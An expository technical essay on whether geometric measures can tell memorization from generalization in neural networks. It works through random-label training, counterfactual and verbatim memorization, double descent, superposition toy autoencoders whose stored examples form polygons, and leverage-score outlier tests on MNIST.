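# Geometric signatures of memorization and generalization in neural networks

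## What memorizing means and where its geometry could show

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training changes the weights until the function gives the right answers on a set of examples, the training set. The network can reach those answers by memorization, storing the examples one at a time, or by generalization, finding a rule that also holds for examples outside the training set. Its answers on the training set look the same either way, so some researchers look for differences in the arrangement of its internal activity, viewed as points in space, in the size of its weights, or in the shape of the error surface around the trained solution. A geometric signature is a number or shape that is supposed to differ between memorizing and generalizing networks.

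### A network small enough to work out by hand

A simple example is a network that takes one number, x, and returns one number, with a hidden layer of three units in between. Each unit, usually called a ReLU, has a threshold b and computes max(x − b, 0), which is zero until x passes b and then rises in a straight line. With thresholds 0, 1.5 and 2.5, the input 1 produces the hidden activations (1, 0, 0), the input 2 produces (2, 0.5, 0) and the input 3 produces (3, 1.5, 0.5). Each triple is a hidden vector, or representation, a point in three-dimensional space that stands for one input. The output is a weighted sum of the three activations.

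Suppose the training inputs 1, 2 and 3 have the answers 1, 2 and 3. Output weights of (1, 0, 0) fit these examples exactly, and the network returns 4 for the unseen input 4. If the answers are shuffled to 3, 1 and 2, output weights of (3, −10, 16) fit them exactly, and the network returns 11 for the input 4. The loss measures the error, here as the average squared difference between output and answer. Training loss, on the three training examples, is zero in both cases. Test loss, on the held-back input 4 with its proper answer 4, is zero for the first set of weights and 49 for the second.

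A network can fail on new inputs even when its training answers are correct. If the first threshold is moved to 0.5 and the answers stay at 1, 2, 3, the only output weights that fit are (2, −2, 2). Training loss is again zero, but the network returns 5 for the input 4.

The construction works at any size. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues proved in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016) that a two-layer network of this kind with 2n + d weights can reproduce any answers on n distinct inputs of d numbers each. Their proof projects the inputs onto a line and puts one threshold just below each projected input. The output weights can then be solved for one after another, because each new unit gives zero for all the earlier inputs. For three inputs of one number each, this gives seven weights, counting the thresholds, as in the example.

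An algorithm called gradient descent sets the weights. It starts from random values and repeatedly shifts them all slightly in a direction that lowers the training loss. Many settings of the weights bring the training loss to zero, and some of them generalize much better than others.

### Three definitions of memorization

The simplest measure is the gap between training and test performance. On CIFAR10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, one of the networks in the 2016 paper correctly classified every training image and 85.75% of the test images, a gap of about 14 points. But the gap is a single number for the whole network, so it can't be used to identify which of the 50,000 training images the network stored.

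A second approach makes memorization the only option. Zhang and colleagues replaced every CIFAR10 label with a random class and trained the same network again. Random labels have no relation to the images, so there is no rule to learn. The network still reached 100% accuracy on the training set, with 9.78% on the test set, which is chance level for ten classes. Training needed no change to the learning-rate schedule and took longer only by a small constant factor. On ImageNet, with about 1.28 million training images in 1,000 classes, training accuracy on random labels reached 95.20%. These results were surprising at the time because standard theory attributed good test performance to a model's limited capacity, yet this kind of network had enough capacity to memorize its training data. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) still concludes that such a learning algorithm generalizes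 well despite having no simple model class.

A network trained on random labels has certainly memorized them, which makes it a natural comparison case for any proposed signature. *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?* (2020) reports that when such networks were trained further on fresh images, the earlier training sometimes helped and sometimes hurt. The networks had therefore also learned something about the images themselves, so the comparison case is slightly impure.

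Counterfactual memorization works at the level of the single example. The idea goes back to Feldman's *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (2019): an algorithm memorizes a label if the trained model predicts it and a model trained without that one example probably would not. Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, carried this over to text (Chiyuan Zhang is first author here and on the random-label paper). For a document x,

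mem(x) = average performance on x of models trained with x − average performance on x of models trained without x.

In terms of loss, this is how much worse the loss on x gets when x is left out of training. They trained 400 language models, each on a random quarter of about two million documents, so roughly 100 models trained on any given document and roughly 300 did not. They measured performance as the share of tokens (words or pieces of words) that a model predicted correctly. A press notice in capital letters scored 0.65. A stock-options notice written from a template scored 0.04, since a model can learn the template from the many other notices that use it. The very hardest documents also scored low, because even the models that had trained on them could not predict them.

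### A verse that is both stored and general

These definitions can give different answers for a much-quoted text. In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) measured the probability that a language model, given 50 tokens of a book, reproduces the next 50 exactly. As a check, they tested 14 models on four books published in 2025, after all the models were released. They could not extract any passage unique to those books, but they did extract a Bible verse, Mark 5:13, that appears in one of them, the novel *The Emperor of Gladness*.

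This does not count as memorization when measured by the gap between training and test performance, because the verse also appeared in text written after training, and the model predicted it well there too.

Reproducing a passage word for word counts as memorization by the standard of random labels. Grammar and general knowledge leave many continuations open, so the model must have stored the exact wording, just as it must store a shuffled label. By contrast, for prose in the new books that was really new, Cooper and colleagues found no 50-token continuation with a probability as high as 10⁻⁸ percent.

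The result of a counterfactual test depends on which training text one removes. Removing a single web page that quotes the verse changes hardly anything, because the other copies remain. Zhang and colleagues saw this effect among some 38,000 news documents with near-duplicates, where the score fell as the number of duplicates rose (a correlation of −0.39). Removing every page that contains the verse should make the model lose it, giving a high score. One could go on to remove every page with any Gospel passage, then every page in the English of the King James Bible, but by then most people would call the lost performance generalization. There is no obvious place to stop. *SoK* (2023), a survey of memorization in large language models, acknowledges this and works with an intuitive notion of memorization.

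*Recite, Reconstruct, Recollect* (Prashanth, Deng and colleagues, 2024) divides memorization into three kinds. Recitation is reproducing text that has at least six duplicates in the training data, such as Bible quotes. Reconstruction is completing a predictable pattern, such as a numbered list, which a model can do without having seen that list. Recollection covers all other memorized text. Recitation made up most of what the models studied reproduced, but the share of recollection grew with model size, from 4.49% at 70 million weights to 11.34% at 12 billion.

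Word-for-word output is therefore weak evidence unless we know how often a model would produce unseen text of the same kind. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, measured this baseline for Wikipedia. OLMo 2 32B correctly continued 7.54% of passages from its training data for 10 tokens, compared with 1.84% of passages written after its training ended. For 50 tokens, the rates were 0.74% and 0.04%, which separates the two groups much more clearly. Tiwari, Trachtenberg and Suh (2026), in *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization*, compare a continuation's probability after its own opening with its probability after random other openings. In the largest OPT and Llama models they tested, 55% to 90% of the sequences that earlier criteria labelled as memorized turned out to be common text.

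Storing training examples can also help a network generalize. Feldman argues that real data have a long tail of rare types, some with a single training example, and that a network that fails to store that example will probably get the next one of its type wrong. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) extends this argument to new combinations of rare items. Quoted scripture is a different case. According to *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (2024), the texts that language models reproduce verbatim are "neither long-tail nor noisy".

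For a question about geometry, the most useful definition of memorization is fitting training examples in a way that does not carry over to new examples from the same source. Generalization is correct behaviour on examples outside the training set. Under these definitions, a network that has stored Mark 5:13 word for word generalizes when it correctly predicts the verse in new text that quotes it. A geometric signature that responds to storage itself will wrongly classify this case as memorization.

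### Double descent, grokking and superposition

In double descent, test error falls, rises and falls again as model capacity, training time or the amount of data increases. Belkin, Hsu, Ma and Mandal named the curve in *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off* (2018), where they varied model capacity. The error peaks where a model can just barely fit its training set. The hand-built network is at that point, because three output weights and three examples leave only one possible fit, however extreme. A larger model has many possible fits, and training can find a less extreme one. *Understanding the Double Descent Phenomenon in Deep Learning* (2024) illustrates the effect over training time with image classifiers trained on CIFAR10 with 15% of the labels deliberately wrong. *More Data Can Hurt for Linear Regression* (2019) explains that extra examples can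 make a model of fixed size worse by pushing it to the limit of what it can fit. Double descent is not limited to neural networks, and *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) reproduces it in a linear model and traces it back to work three decades before it was named. According to *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025), it generally does not appear in studies of how language models improve with size, perhaps because early stopping, which ends training before the fit is complete, removes it.

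Grokking is good test performance that appears long after a network has fitted its training set. Power and colleagues described it in 2022 on small arithmetic tasks, and modular addition (clock arithmetic) is now the usual test case. Davies, Langosco and Krueger (2023), in *Unifying Grokking and Double Descent*, propose that both phenomena occur because networks first learn patterns that are quick to learn but generalize poorly, then replace them with slower-learned patterns that generalize well. In support, they found that grokking also occurs across model sizes, with test performance improving only in models much larger than needed to fit the training set. Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Unified View of Grokking, Double Descent and Emergent Abilities*, describe a competition between memorizing and generalizing circuits, and found that the outcome depends on the amount of data. A network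 with 64 hidden dimensions reached near-perfect test accuracy on modular addition from 3,000 examples, while one with 32 needed 4,000. Grokking is convenient for finding geometric signatures because the same network, trained on the same data, first memorizes and later generalizes.

Neural networks usually represent features, which are properties of the input, as directions in activation space. A network in superposition represents more features than it has dimensions by using directions that are not at right angles. For example, three features fit into a plane if their directions are 120 degrees apart. These features interfere with each other, so when one is fully on, a reading along either of the others gives −0.5 instead of 0. A unit that sets negative values to zero can remove that error, so interference does little harm as long as features rarely occur together. A single training example,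 treated as a feature, is about as rare as a feature can be, so a network could plausibly store memorized data in superposition. The simplest place to look for this is a toy autoencoder, a small network that compresses its input through a narrow layer and then reconstructs it.

### Where a signature can live, and what it can claim

A signature can appear in the activations, the weights or the loss landscape, and the hand-built network shows why it matters which of these is measured. With thresholds 0, 1.5 and 2.5, the hidden vectors are the same three points whether the answers are in order or shuffled, so no measurement of them could distinguish the two cases. But the norm of the output weights, the square root of the sum of their squares, is 1 for the ordered answers and about 19 for the shuffled ones.

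The loss landscape is the training loss pictured as height over the space of all possible weights. Its curvature is how sharply it bends upward as the weights move in some direction. In the ordered network, the third unit has an output weight of zero, so moving its threshold slightly has no effect and the curvature in that direction is 0. In the shuffled network it is about 171. But if only the output weights move, the curvature is the same in both networks. This is an instance of a result that Zhang and colleagues point out in the random-label paper, that every solution of a linear model that fits perfectly has the same curvature. A real network also adjusts its thresholds during training, so its hidden vectors may well come to differ between the two cases, but only experiments can show whether they do.

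Someone who calls a number a signature of generalization may mean any of four things, which need different evidence.

The weakest claim is that the signature and generalization occur together in the networks examined. Huang and colleagues report this for grokking, where the weight norm tends to fall as the network comes to generalize.

The signature is not necessary for generalization. In the same experiments, networks too small to store all their training data also began to generalize partway through training, and their norm typically rose. In the hand-built example, multiplying the ordered network's output weights by 20 and dividing its input weight and thresholds by 20 leaves its function unchanged but raises the norm of its output weights to 20, above the shuffled network's 19.

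If the signature causes generalization, changing it should change test performance, so testing the causal claim requires an intervention. For the norm, the obvious intervention is weight decay, which shrinks all weights slightly at each training step. In the CIFAR10 experiments of 2016, weight decay raised test accuracy from 85.75% to 86.03%, but lowered it from 89.31% to 89.05% when training also used randomly cropped images. These results give little support for a strong causal role, though weight decay also alters training in other ways, which makes it an imprecise test of the norm itself.

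Finally, the claim may be that the signature can detect memorization, meaning that someone with the network but no held-out data could compute the number and decide how the network solves its task. The signature does not have to be a cause, since a by-product can also be a reliable indicator. A cause may even be useless for detection if its normal size varies between architectures. Detection requires a threshold fixed in advance and a known rate of false alarms. Cooper and colleagues (2026) obtain both for extracted text by first scoring passages that the model cannot have memorized. The equivalent for a geometric signature would be to first measure it on comparable networks that have been shown to generalize.

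## Polygons of features and polygons of data points in a toy model

A geometric signature is easiest to test in a network whose hidden vectors can be plotted in two dimensions. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) studied such a network, an autoencoder with as few as two hidden dimensions, and found that its features can form the corners of a regular polygon. A few months later, in *Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent*, Henighan, Carter and colleagues (2023) trained the same kind of network on small datasets and found polygons whose corners were single training examples. These polygons of training examples are an unusually clear candidate for a signature of memorization, and most of the result can be derived by hand.

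### Features as corners

The input is a list x of n numbers, each giving the strength of one feature. The network compresses the list to m numbers by multiplying it by a matrix of weights, h = Wx. It then reconstructs the input with the transpose of the same matrix:

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b).

Column i of W, written Wᵢ, is the direction that represents feature i. If feature i has value 1 and all the others are 0, the hidden vector h equals Wᵢ. To reconstruct feature i, the network takes the dot product of h and Wᵢ, which is large when the two vectors are long and point the same way. It then adds a bias bᵢ and replaces a negative result with zero. Training minimizes the squared difference between x and x′.

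Elhage and colleagues generated the inputs artificially. Each feature was zero with a fixed probability, called its sparsity, and otherwise took a random strength between 0 and 1. Without the final ReLU, the network can do no better than keep the m most important features and drop the rest. With the ReLU, the result depends on sparsity. In one demonstration, the network had five features of unequal importance and two hidden dimensions. When the features were always on, it kept the two most important ones, at right angles to each other. At 80% sparsity it kept four, in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90% it kept all five, arranged in a pentagon.

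When two features point in opposite directions, their interference is negative, so the ReLU removes it unless both features are on. In a pentagon, neighbouring features are 72 degrees apart, so each one produces a small positive output for its two neighbours. A slightly negative bias can cancel this output, and longer feature vectors make up for the signal the bias removes.

To measure how much room a feature has, Elhage and colleagues defined its dimensionality as

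Dᵢ = ‖Wᵢ‖² / Σⱼ (Ŵᵢ · Wⱼ)²,

where ‖Wᵢ‖ is the length of Wᵢ and Ŵᵢ is the same vector scaled to length 1. The denominator adds up everything that lies along the direction of feature i, including the feature itself. A feature with a direction to itself scores 1, each member of an opposite pair scores 1/2, and a feature that the network has not learned scores 0.

In a regular pentagon, the vectors all have the same length, so length cancels out and each feature's dimensionality is 1 divided by the sum of the squared cosines of the angles from its corner to all five corners, including itself. The squared cosines are 1, 0.095, 0.655, 0.655 and 0.095, which add up to 2.5, so each feature has a dimensionality of 0.4. For a regular polygon with T corners, where T is at least 3, the squared cosines add up to T/2 and each feature has a dimensionality of 2/T.

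Polygons also form in networks with more than two hidden dimensions. In a network with 400 equally important features and 30 hidden dimensions, the features' dimensionalities clustered at a few fractions, including 3/4 (a tetrahedron), 2/3 (a triangle), 1/2 (an opposite pair) and 2/5 (a pentagon). These shapes are all polytopes, a term that covers polygons, polyhedra and their higher-dimensional relatives. Elhage and colleagues suspected that such regular structure was partly specific to their toy model, and the model's mathematics does favour it. According to *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (2023), regular polygons of five, six, seven or eight features, with any remaining features left out, are critical points of the loss, where its slope is zero in every direction. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) distinguishes partial representations,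 which leave some features out, from full ones, which give every feature a direction.

### Training examples as corners

Elhage and colleagues trained their network on an unlimited supply of fresh inputs, so it had no fixed examples to memorize. Henighan and colleagues used a fixed training set of T examples and varied T. Each example had 10,000 features, and each feature was zero with probability 0.999, so about ten were nonzero in each example. They scaled every example to length 1, and the network compressed it to two hidden dimensions. They trained for 50,000 updates, each computed on the whole training set, with a weight decay of 0.01.

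For small T, the columns of W look disordered when plotted. But the hidden vectors of the training examples, hᵢ = Wxᵢ, lie at the corners of a regular polygon with T sides. The network represents each example as if it were a feature. Henighan and colleagues therefore distinguished "data point features" from "generalizing features" and suggested that a network memorizes when it operates on data point features, though they expected this theory to be too simple.

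The dimensionality of a data point has the same form as before, with hidden vectors in place of columns:

D(xᵢ) = ‖hᵢ‖² / Σⱼ (ĥᵢ · hⱼ)²,

where the sum runs over all the training examples. If T examples form a regular polygon, each has a dimensionality of 2/T, and Henighan and colleagues measured just this in the small-data runs.

The researchers chose the setting to make the effect as strong as possible and had to tune the training carefully to get it. The plots are clearest when the examples share almost no active features and have similar lengths. Even then, some runs left the points on two circles of different sizes instead of one.

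### How a polygon stores its examples

Reproducing 30 examples, each a list of 10,000 numbers, from only two hidden numbers depends on the examples being orthogonal, meaning that the dot product of any two is zero. Features are never negative here, so the dot product is zero only when the two examples have no active feature in common. In the actual data, two examples share an active feature about 1% of the time, so a small training set is close to orthogonal.

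Suppose the hidden vectors lie at the corners of a regular polygon, at a distance r from its centre, and feature k is on only in example j, at strength xⱼₖ. If its column is Wₖ = xⱼₖhⱼ, then all the features of example j point to the same corner. Because the example has length 1, its hidden vector is exactly hⱼ.

Now feed in example i. The dot product of hᵢ and hⱼ is r² cos θ, where θ is the angle between their corners. Before the ReLU, the output for feature k is therefore

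xⱼₖ r² cos θ + bₖ.

Choose the bias bₖ = −xⱼₖ(r² − 1). The output becomes

xⱼₖ [1 − r²(1 − cos θ)].

For the features of example i itself, θ is zero and the output is exactly right. For the features of every other example the output should be zero, and the ReLU ensures this as long as the bracket is not positive. The nearest corners are the hardest case. They are 2π/T apart, so the shortest hidden vectors that work satisfy

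r²(1 − cos(2π/T)) = 1.

For five examples, r² is 1.447 and r is about 1.2. When the model receives one example, its output before the bias is 1.447 times the stored strength for that example's own features, 0.447 times the stored strength for the two neighbours' features, and negative for the features of the two far corners. The bias then subtracts 0.447 times the stored strength from every feature. This leaves the correct strength for the example's own features and zero for its neighbours', and the ReLU sets the negative values to zero.

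More corners mean a smaller gap between neighbours, so the network needs longer vectors to tell them apart. The formula gives the following requirements:

| Examples stored | Dimensionality of each | Hidden length r | Norm of W | Norm of b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.4 | 1.2 | 2.7 | 1.0 |
| 10 | 0.2 | 2.3 | 7.2 | 13.4 |
| 30 | 0.067 | 6.8 | 37 | 245 |
| 100 | 0.02 | 22.5 | 225 | 5,058 |

The hidden length grows almost in proportion to T, with no upper limit. Henighan and colleagues point out that, with unlimited numerical precision, the network can in principle memorize any number of orthogonal examples of length 1.

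A pentagon of features can't be this exact. A fixed bias can cancel the overlap between stored examples perfectly because each example always has the same strength. A feature's strength varies, so the best bias for features is a compromise. For example, with the same r² of 1.447 and a bias of −0.447, a feature at strength 1 comes out as 1, but a feature at strength 0.5 comes out as 0.28.

In the experiments, the lengths of the hidden vectors rose with dataset size, peaked at around 30 examples, fell steeply in the middle range of dataset sizes and then levelled off. The norms of W and b followed the same trend. The derivation explains the rise. It also explains why the norm of b starts below the norm of W and then overtakes it, as Adam Jermyn reported when he repeated the experiment. By the formula, the norms should cross at seven examples.

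The geometry requires ever longer vectors, so it doesn't explain the peak near 30, but the length of training may. The optimizer, AdamW, usually moves each weight by at most about the learning rate per update, and the learning rates add up to about 25 over the 50,000 updates. The strongest features have strengths of around 0.5, so 30 examples already require biases of about −22, and 100 examples require about −250. On this estimate, a run of that length could not have reached the polygon for 100 examples.

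The low weight norm at large T is easier to understand, since a pentagon of features needs only short vectors. But a pentagon of five stored examples also needs only short vectors. In this model, the norm depends on how many features or examples the network represents in its two dimensions, so a small norm doesn't rule out memorization.

The polygon depends on the network having too few hidden dimensions to give each example its own. *Generalization of Diffusion Models Arises with a Balanced Representation Space* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) analyses a different autoencoder, which removes noise from its input and applies its ReLU in the hidden layer. (Diffusion models generate images by removing noise step by step.) The paper proves that if there are at least as many hidden units as training examples, and the examples point away from each other, training can settle on a solution that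 gives each example its own unit. A stored example then activates almost only that unit. By the definition above, its dimensionality is close to 1, compared with 0.067 for one of 30 examples on a polygon, so a cutoff suited to one network would fail in the other.

### From few examples to many

With about 5,000 examples or more, Henighan and colleagues found the solution that Elhage and colleagues had seen with unlimited data. Five features had a large dimensionality, and their columns formed a pentagon. The network largely ignored the other 9,995. The dimensionality of each of the five was somewhat less than 0.4, probably because the many small leftover vectors add up in the denominator.

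The hidden vectors of the training examples also form a pentagon in this regime. Most examples contain none of the five features, and nearly all the rest contain just one, which makes their hidden vectors point toward a corner. A pentagon in a plot of hidden vectors can therefore mean either five stored examples or five learned features.

The dimensionality of data points distinguishes these cases, but it needs a correction for dataset size. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the dimensionalities of any set of vectors in two dimensions add up to at most 2. The average over T examples therefore can't exceed 2/T, so it has to fall as the dataset grows, whatever the network does. A change in strategy is suggested by the dimensionalities of data points dropping below 2/T while those of a few features rise towards 0.4.

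Between about 700 and 5,000 examples, neither plot showed a clear structure. Test loss, averaged over four training sets of each size, had a bump in this range. Henighan and colleagues interpreted it as double descent, caused by the change from storing data points to storing features. They also varied the number of hidden dimensions and again found regions where more data or a larger network raised the test loss. In networks with four hidden dimensions, where training is more reliable, longer training enlarged the bump and a weight decay of 1.0 removed it.

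The bump was small, with the test loss in the middle range reaching about 1.01. A network that outputs only zeros has a loss of 1, because every input has length 1. The gain from generalizing is even smaller, since perfectly reconstructing five out of 10,000 equally common features would lower the loss by only 0.05%. The pentagon shows clearly that the network has found features of the data source, but the network reconstructs almost nothing of a typical new input.

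Henighan and colleagues were also puzzled that double descent appeared without label noise, since the correct output is the input itself. They attributed it to the compression, which cannot carry 10,000 features through two dimensions without error. Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues (2023), in *Double Descent Demystified*, make this more precise for linear regression, which fits a weighted sum of the inputs. In their analysis, the test error peaks when three conditions hold together: the training inputs vary only slightly in some direction, the test inputs vary a lot in that direction, and even the best possible model of the given type leaves errors that correlate with the inputs' variation in that direction. These errors can be entirely predictable, such as those from fitting a straight line to a curve. On artificial data and three real datasets, removing any one of the three conditions removed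 the peak.

### Replications and a correction

Henighan and colleagues published their paper with comments from two outside researchers who had repeated the experiment. Marius Hobbhahn used 1,000 features that were zero with probability 0.99, so about ten were again nonzero at a time. He found double descent and similar arrangements of features and hidden vectors, but the transition occurred at training sets a tenth as large. The effect also appeared with other loss functions and with a ReLU added to the hidden layer.

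Jermyn kept the original settings, as far as he could tell, and saw the same regimes at different dataset sizes. His middle regime began at around 100 examples instead of 700, and generalizing features appeared at 20,000 instead of 5,000. Between those sizes, test loss reached 5,000, compared with 1.01 in the original. Neither he nor the original team could find the cause of these differences. They agreed that the pattern had held up, and the team said the exact location of the transition mattered little in a toy problem.

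Jermyn then tested two hypotheses about what determines where the transition occurs. The first was that weight decay limits the length of the vectors until the polygon can no longer hold all the examples. If so, stronger weight decay should make generalizing features appear at smaller training sets, but it didn't. The second was that each feature must appear several times, in different combinations, before the network can separate it from the others. The transition should then depend on the expected number of appearances per feature, which is T times the probability that a feature is on. This prediction held up well across very different sparsities, with generalizing features appearing once each feature had occurred about ten times. For the original settings that means about 10,000 examples, between the team's 5,000 and Jermyn's 20,000. With more hidden dimensions the curves lined up less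 closely, and Jermyn thought other factors were probably involved.

In July 2023, Jermyn, Olah and Henighan published a correction in *Circuits Updates*, a collection of preliminary notes from Anthropic's interpretability team. They had retrained the toy model with various learning rates and concluded that the messy middle regime was an optimization failure, in which the original training had missed a better solution. The memorizing solution has the lowest training loss up to about 500,000 examples. Beyond that, the generalizing solution has the lowest loss, and the switch is abrupt.

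A rough count makes the large number plausible. If a network outputs only zeros, each of the T training examples adds 1 to the total error, so storing one example perfectly removes 1. Reconstructing five of the 10,000 features perfectly removes T/2,000. With 10,000 training examples, storing five examples reduces the error by the same amount as reconstructing the five features. With 500,000, the network would have to store 250 examples to match it, which is a lot for two dimensions but possible in principle.

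The correction changes the explanation of the double descent. In the original experiments, generalizing features appeared from about 5,000 examples, but if training always found the lowest training loss, they would appear only from about 500,000. Between these sizes, the network generalized because training failed to find the memorizing solution, which would have fitted the data better. Consistent with this, Jermyn had noticed that at 10,000 examples some networks briefly learned generalizing features and then lost them before training ended. His rule of ten appearances probably describes when gradient descent can find the generalizing features rather than when they minimize the training loss, since at 500,000 examples each feature has appeared about 500 times.

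The bump in test loss is still a real observation, which three people found in separate runs. It probably marks the point where this training procedure stops finding good polygons, which would also explain why Jermyn's thresholds differed so much from the team's. It can't mark the point where features become the better way to fit the data. The correction concerns training loss, so it leaves open how test loss would behave around 500,000 examples. Nor does it show that double descent is an artifact of having only two dimensions, because the bump also appeared in the larger, more reliable networks. The team expected such optimization failures to be much less common in realistic models.

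The second finding in the update matters more for the signature. As the dataset grows from about 1,000 to 500,000 examples, the memorizing solution gradually shifts from storing single examples to storing clusters of examples that share features. With 1,000 examples, each one already shares a feature with about ten others, which makes exact storage difficult. A search for single data points with unusually high dimensionality could miss this kind of memorization. The clusters also blur the distinction between memorization and generalization, because if all the examples in a cluster share one feature and little else, the cluster's direction is close to that feature's direction. The two solutions remain distinct in training loss, where Anthropic's team found a sharp crossover, but it might not be clear from a plot of a cluster solution which of the two it is.

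### When storing examples is the better hypothesis

In an online discussion of the paper, a reader questioned whether the data-point solution should be called memorization. The data can be described either as random combinations of 10,000 rare features or as T features, one for each example and active only in that example. The experimenters know that the first description is correct because they wrote the program that generated the data. But the network is trained only on the T examples, and if T is below 10,000, the second description explains them equally well with fewer features.

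The reader pointed out that the obvious objection to the second description, that nothing learned from one example helps with another, also applies to the first when the examples hardly overlap. A feature that occurs in one example then gives the network almost no information about the rest. Calling one solution general and the other memorized requires a judgement, not contained in the training set, about which source of data matters.

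Olah replied that in this setup the feature solution gets the lowest test loss and is the only one to do better than chance. He accepted that other sources could produce similar small datasets for which a different solution would be better. He relied on intuition to judge which kind of source is typical of natural data. He suggested that language probably has an enormous number of very rare features, such as particular people, restaurants and street intersections, many of them present in fewer than one in 10 million tokens. Text that appears many times in a large dataset can also have the same effect as a small dataset. Jermyn's experiments with repeated examples support the point about repeated text, since they show stored examples and general features in the same network.

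The first point is weaker than it looks. If the rule of ten appearances held for language models, a feature present once in 10 million tokens would need about 100 million tokens of text, far less than a current language model trains on. Only much rarer features would still be in the small-data regime. But the rule comes from a two-dimensional toy model, and there is little reason to trust it for models so different.

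Schaeffer and colleagues object more generally that data point features "can (and very often do) generalize", and linear regression shows how. When a linear model has more weights than examples, gradient descent started from zero finds the smallest weights that fit, and these are always a combination of the training inputs. Whether such a model generalizes depends on the examples. Suppose the true rule is to add two numbers. If the only training example is the input (1, 1) with the answer 2, the smallest weights that fit are (1, 1), the training input itself, and the model adds every other pair of numbers correctly. If the only example is (1, 0) with the answer 1, the smallest weights are (1, 0), again the training input, but the model answers 0 for the input (0, 1), where the right answer is 1.

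The autoencoder allows the same comparison without any change to its weights. When the network that has stored five examples as a pentagon receives new inputs from the original random source, most of them share no feature with the stored examples, so the network outputs zeros and its loss is close to 1. If the source is instead a list of only those five examples, every new input is one of them, and the test loss is zero. The network fails to generalize in the first case and succeeds in the second, much like the language models that had stored Mark 5:13. The hidden vectors of the stored examples, and the dimensionalities computed from them, are the same in both cases.

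## Finding the memorized examples inside one network

A pentagon of five stored examples and a pentagon of five learned features are opposite extremes. Most trained networks memorize some examples and handle the rest with general features, so a useful signature has to be measurable for each example separately. Repeating a single example can produce this mixed state in the toy autoencoder.

### One repeated example among 30,000

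Jermyn ran this experiment and described it in a comment on the paper by Henighan and colleagues in the Transformer Circuits Thread. He trained the network with two hidden dimensions on 30,000 examples, one of which appeared five times. The network usually learns five features arranged in a pentagon, but here it learned only four, and the repeated example took the place of the fifth. When several examples were repeated, each displaced one feature, and when more than five were repeated, the network stored five of them and learned none of the features.

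Two or three appearances were not enough to produce this effect, and counting squared errors again suggests why. With T training examples and N features, perfectly storing an example that appears R times reduces the total squared error by R, while perfectly reconstructing one feature reduces it by T/N. It is therefore better to use a corner for the example when R is greater than T/N, which is 3 in this experiment. This condition, which Jermyn also reached by a rougher argument, doesn't depend on how sparse the features are.

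He checked it on networks with 1,000 or 10,000 features and counted an example as memorized if its dimensionality was in the top 0.1%. The results were noisy. For large T/N, networks needed about 0.4 T/N repeats to memorize an example, and for small T/N they needed more than T/N. The factor of 0.4 may arise because the network can reproduce a stored example exactly, but not a feature. Some networks near this threshold stored the repeated example partway through training and later lost it.

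Here the experimenter knows what the features are, and so can tell which of the five corners is the stored example by comparing the hidden vectors with the columns of W. A plot of the corners alone would not show this. Nobody has a list of the features in a real network, but the training examples are still known, so Chris Olah, one of the paper's authors, proposed looking for memorization with a score that needs only their hidden vectors.

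### Maximal data dimensionality is a leverage score

The dimensionality of a data point measures how much room it has along the direction of its own hidden vector. In a real network, a stored example probably also activates some general features, which pull its hidden vector towards those of other examples. Olah therefore allowed any direction v and took the best one:

D*ᵢ = maximum over v of (v · hᵢ)² / Σⱼ (v · hⱼ)².

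The numerator is the squared response of example i along v, and the denominator is the sum of the squared responses of all training examples, including i. This maximal data dimensionality lies between 0 and 1, and it equals 1 if there is a direction along which only example i has a nonzero response.

The maximum has a closed form. Let M = Σⱼ hⱼhⱼᵀ, so that the denominator is vᵀMv. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

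(v · hᵢ)² ≤ (vᵀMv)(hᵢᵀM⁺hᵢ),

with equality when v = M⁺hᵢ. Here M⁺ is the inverse of M, or its pseudo-inverse if the hidden vectors leave some directions empty. Dividing by vᵀMv gives

D*ᵢ = hᵢᵀM⁺hᵢ.

Statisticians call this number the leverage score of example i. In a linear regression from hidden vectors to answers, it is how much the prediction for example i changes when the answer for that example changes by 1. The scores of all examples add up to the rank of M, which is the number of independent directions the hidden vectors occupy.

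For example, take three hidden vectors in the plane, (1, 0), (1, 0) and (1, 1). M has the rows (3, 1) and (1, 1), and its inverse has the rows (0.5, −0.5) and (−0.5, 1.5). The scores are 0.5, 0.5 and 1, which add up to 2. The best direction for the third point is (0, 1), which is orthogonal to the other two vectors. The original dimensionality gives the third point only 2/3, because its own direction overlaps with theirs.

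The formula makes the score awkward to use as a test of memorization. The rank fixes the sum of the scores, so only the differences between examples are informative. Repetition also lowers the score, because R identical examples must share any direction and none of them can score above 1/R. In Jermyn's experiment, each copy of the memorized example could reach at most 0.2. A passage that occurs a thousand times in a training set could reach at most 0.001, even if the network had stored it perfectly. One would have to remove duplicates before computing the scores, although duplicates are a major cause of memorization.

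Olah noted that D* is closely related to the probability of each example under a Gaussian fitted to the activations. When this Gaussian is centred at the origin, the closed form shows that the log-probability of example i is exactly a constant minus T/2 times D*ᵢ. An example with a high D* is therefore an outlier among the hidden vectors.

### Hobbhahn's tests on handwritten digits

Olah computed D* for a network with one hidden layer of 512 units, trained on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. Most training images had similar scores, but a few scored almost 100 times higher than typical ones. These tended to be strangely written digits. He was tempted to think the network had memorized them, but called the evidence "far from conclusive".

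Hobbhahn reproduced the result with 50,000 MNIST images and then varied the conditions. Across random seeds, the sorted curves of scores looked nearly identical and the images came in a similar order, with rank correlations above 0.87 between every pair of networks (1 means the same order). Zeros scored higher on average than ones, and fives higher than eights, as one might expect if the score reflects how irregular a digit is.

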